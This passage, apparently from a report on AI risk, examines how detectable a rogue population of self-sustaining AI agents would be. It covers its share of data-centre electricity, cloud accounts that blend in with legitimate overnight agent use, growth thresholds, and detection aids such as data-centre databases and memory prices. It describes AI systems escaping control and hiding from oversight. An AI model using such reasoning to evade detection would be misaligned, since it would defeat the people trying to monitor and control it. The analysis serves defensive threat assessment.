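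Legitimate use is growing too, which makes any one cluster stand out less. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). A 10-megawatt cluster would be about 0.02% of that, or 0.01% if total use doubled. Because analysts look at individual buildings, this growth wouldn't make the cluster's cooling equipment harder to see, but it would give them more buildings to rule out. Similarly, each company that starts running its own agents overnight makes a rogue agent's cloud account look more normal.

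The population size needed for growth may be falling at the same time. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, raising the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 15% would cut the threshold from about 463 agents to about 90. They recommend remeasuring the threshold for each new generation of models by testing gradually larger groups in controlled conditions.

Some changes make a rogue AI population easier to detect. Epoch AI's growing database of large data centres leaves fewer big sites unexplained, and security companies would learn a great deal from the first confirmed case. Rising memory prices may also help. One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees said that these prices had tripled between 2024 and early 2026, and expected this to push advanced AI towards the large cloud companies, which keep better records than the owners of home computers. But many people already own a graphics card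 that can run Qwen3.8-27B, so expensive memory may not keep agents off home computers for long.
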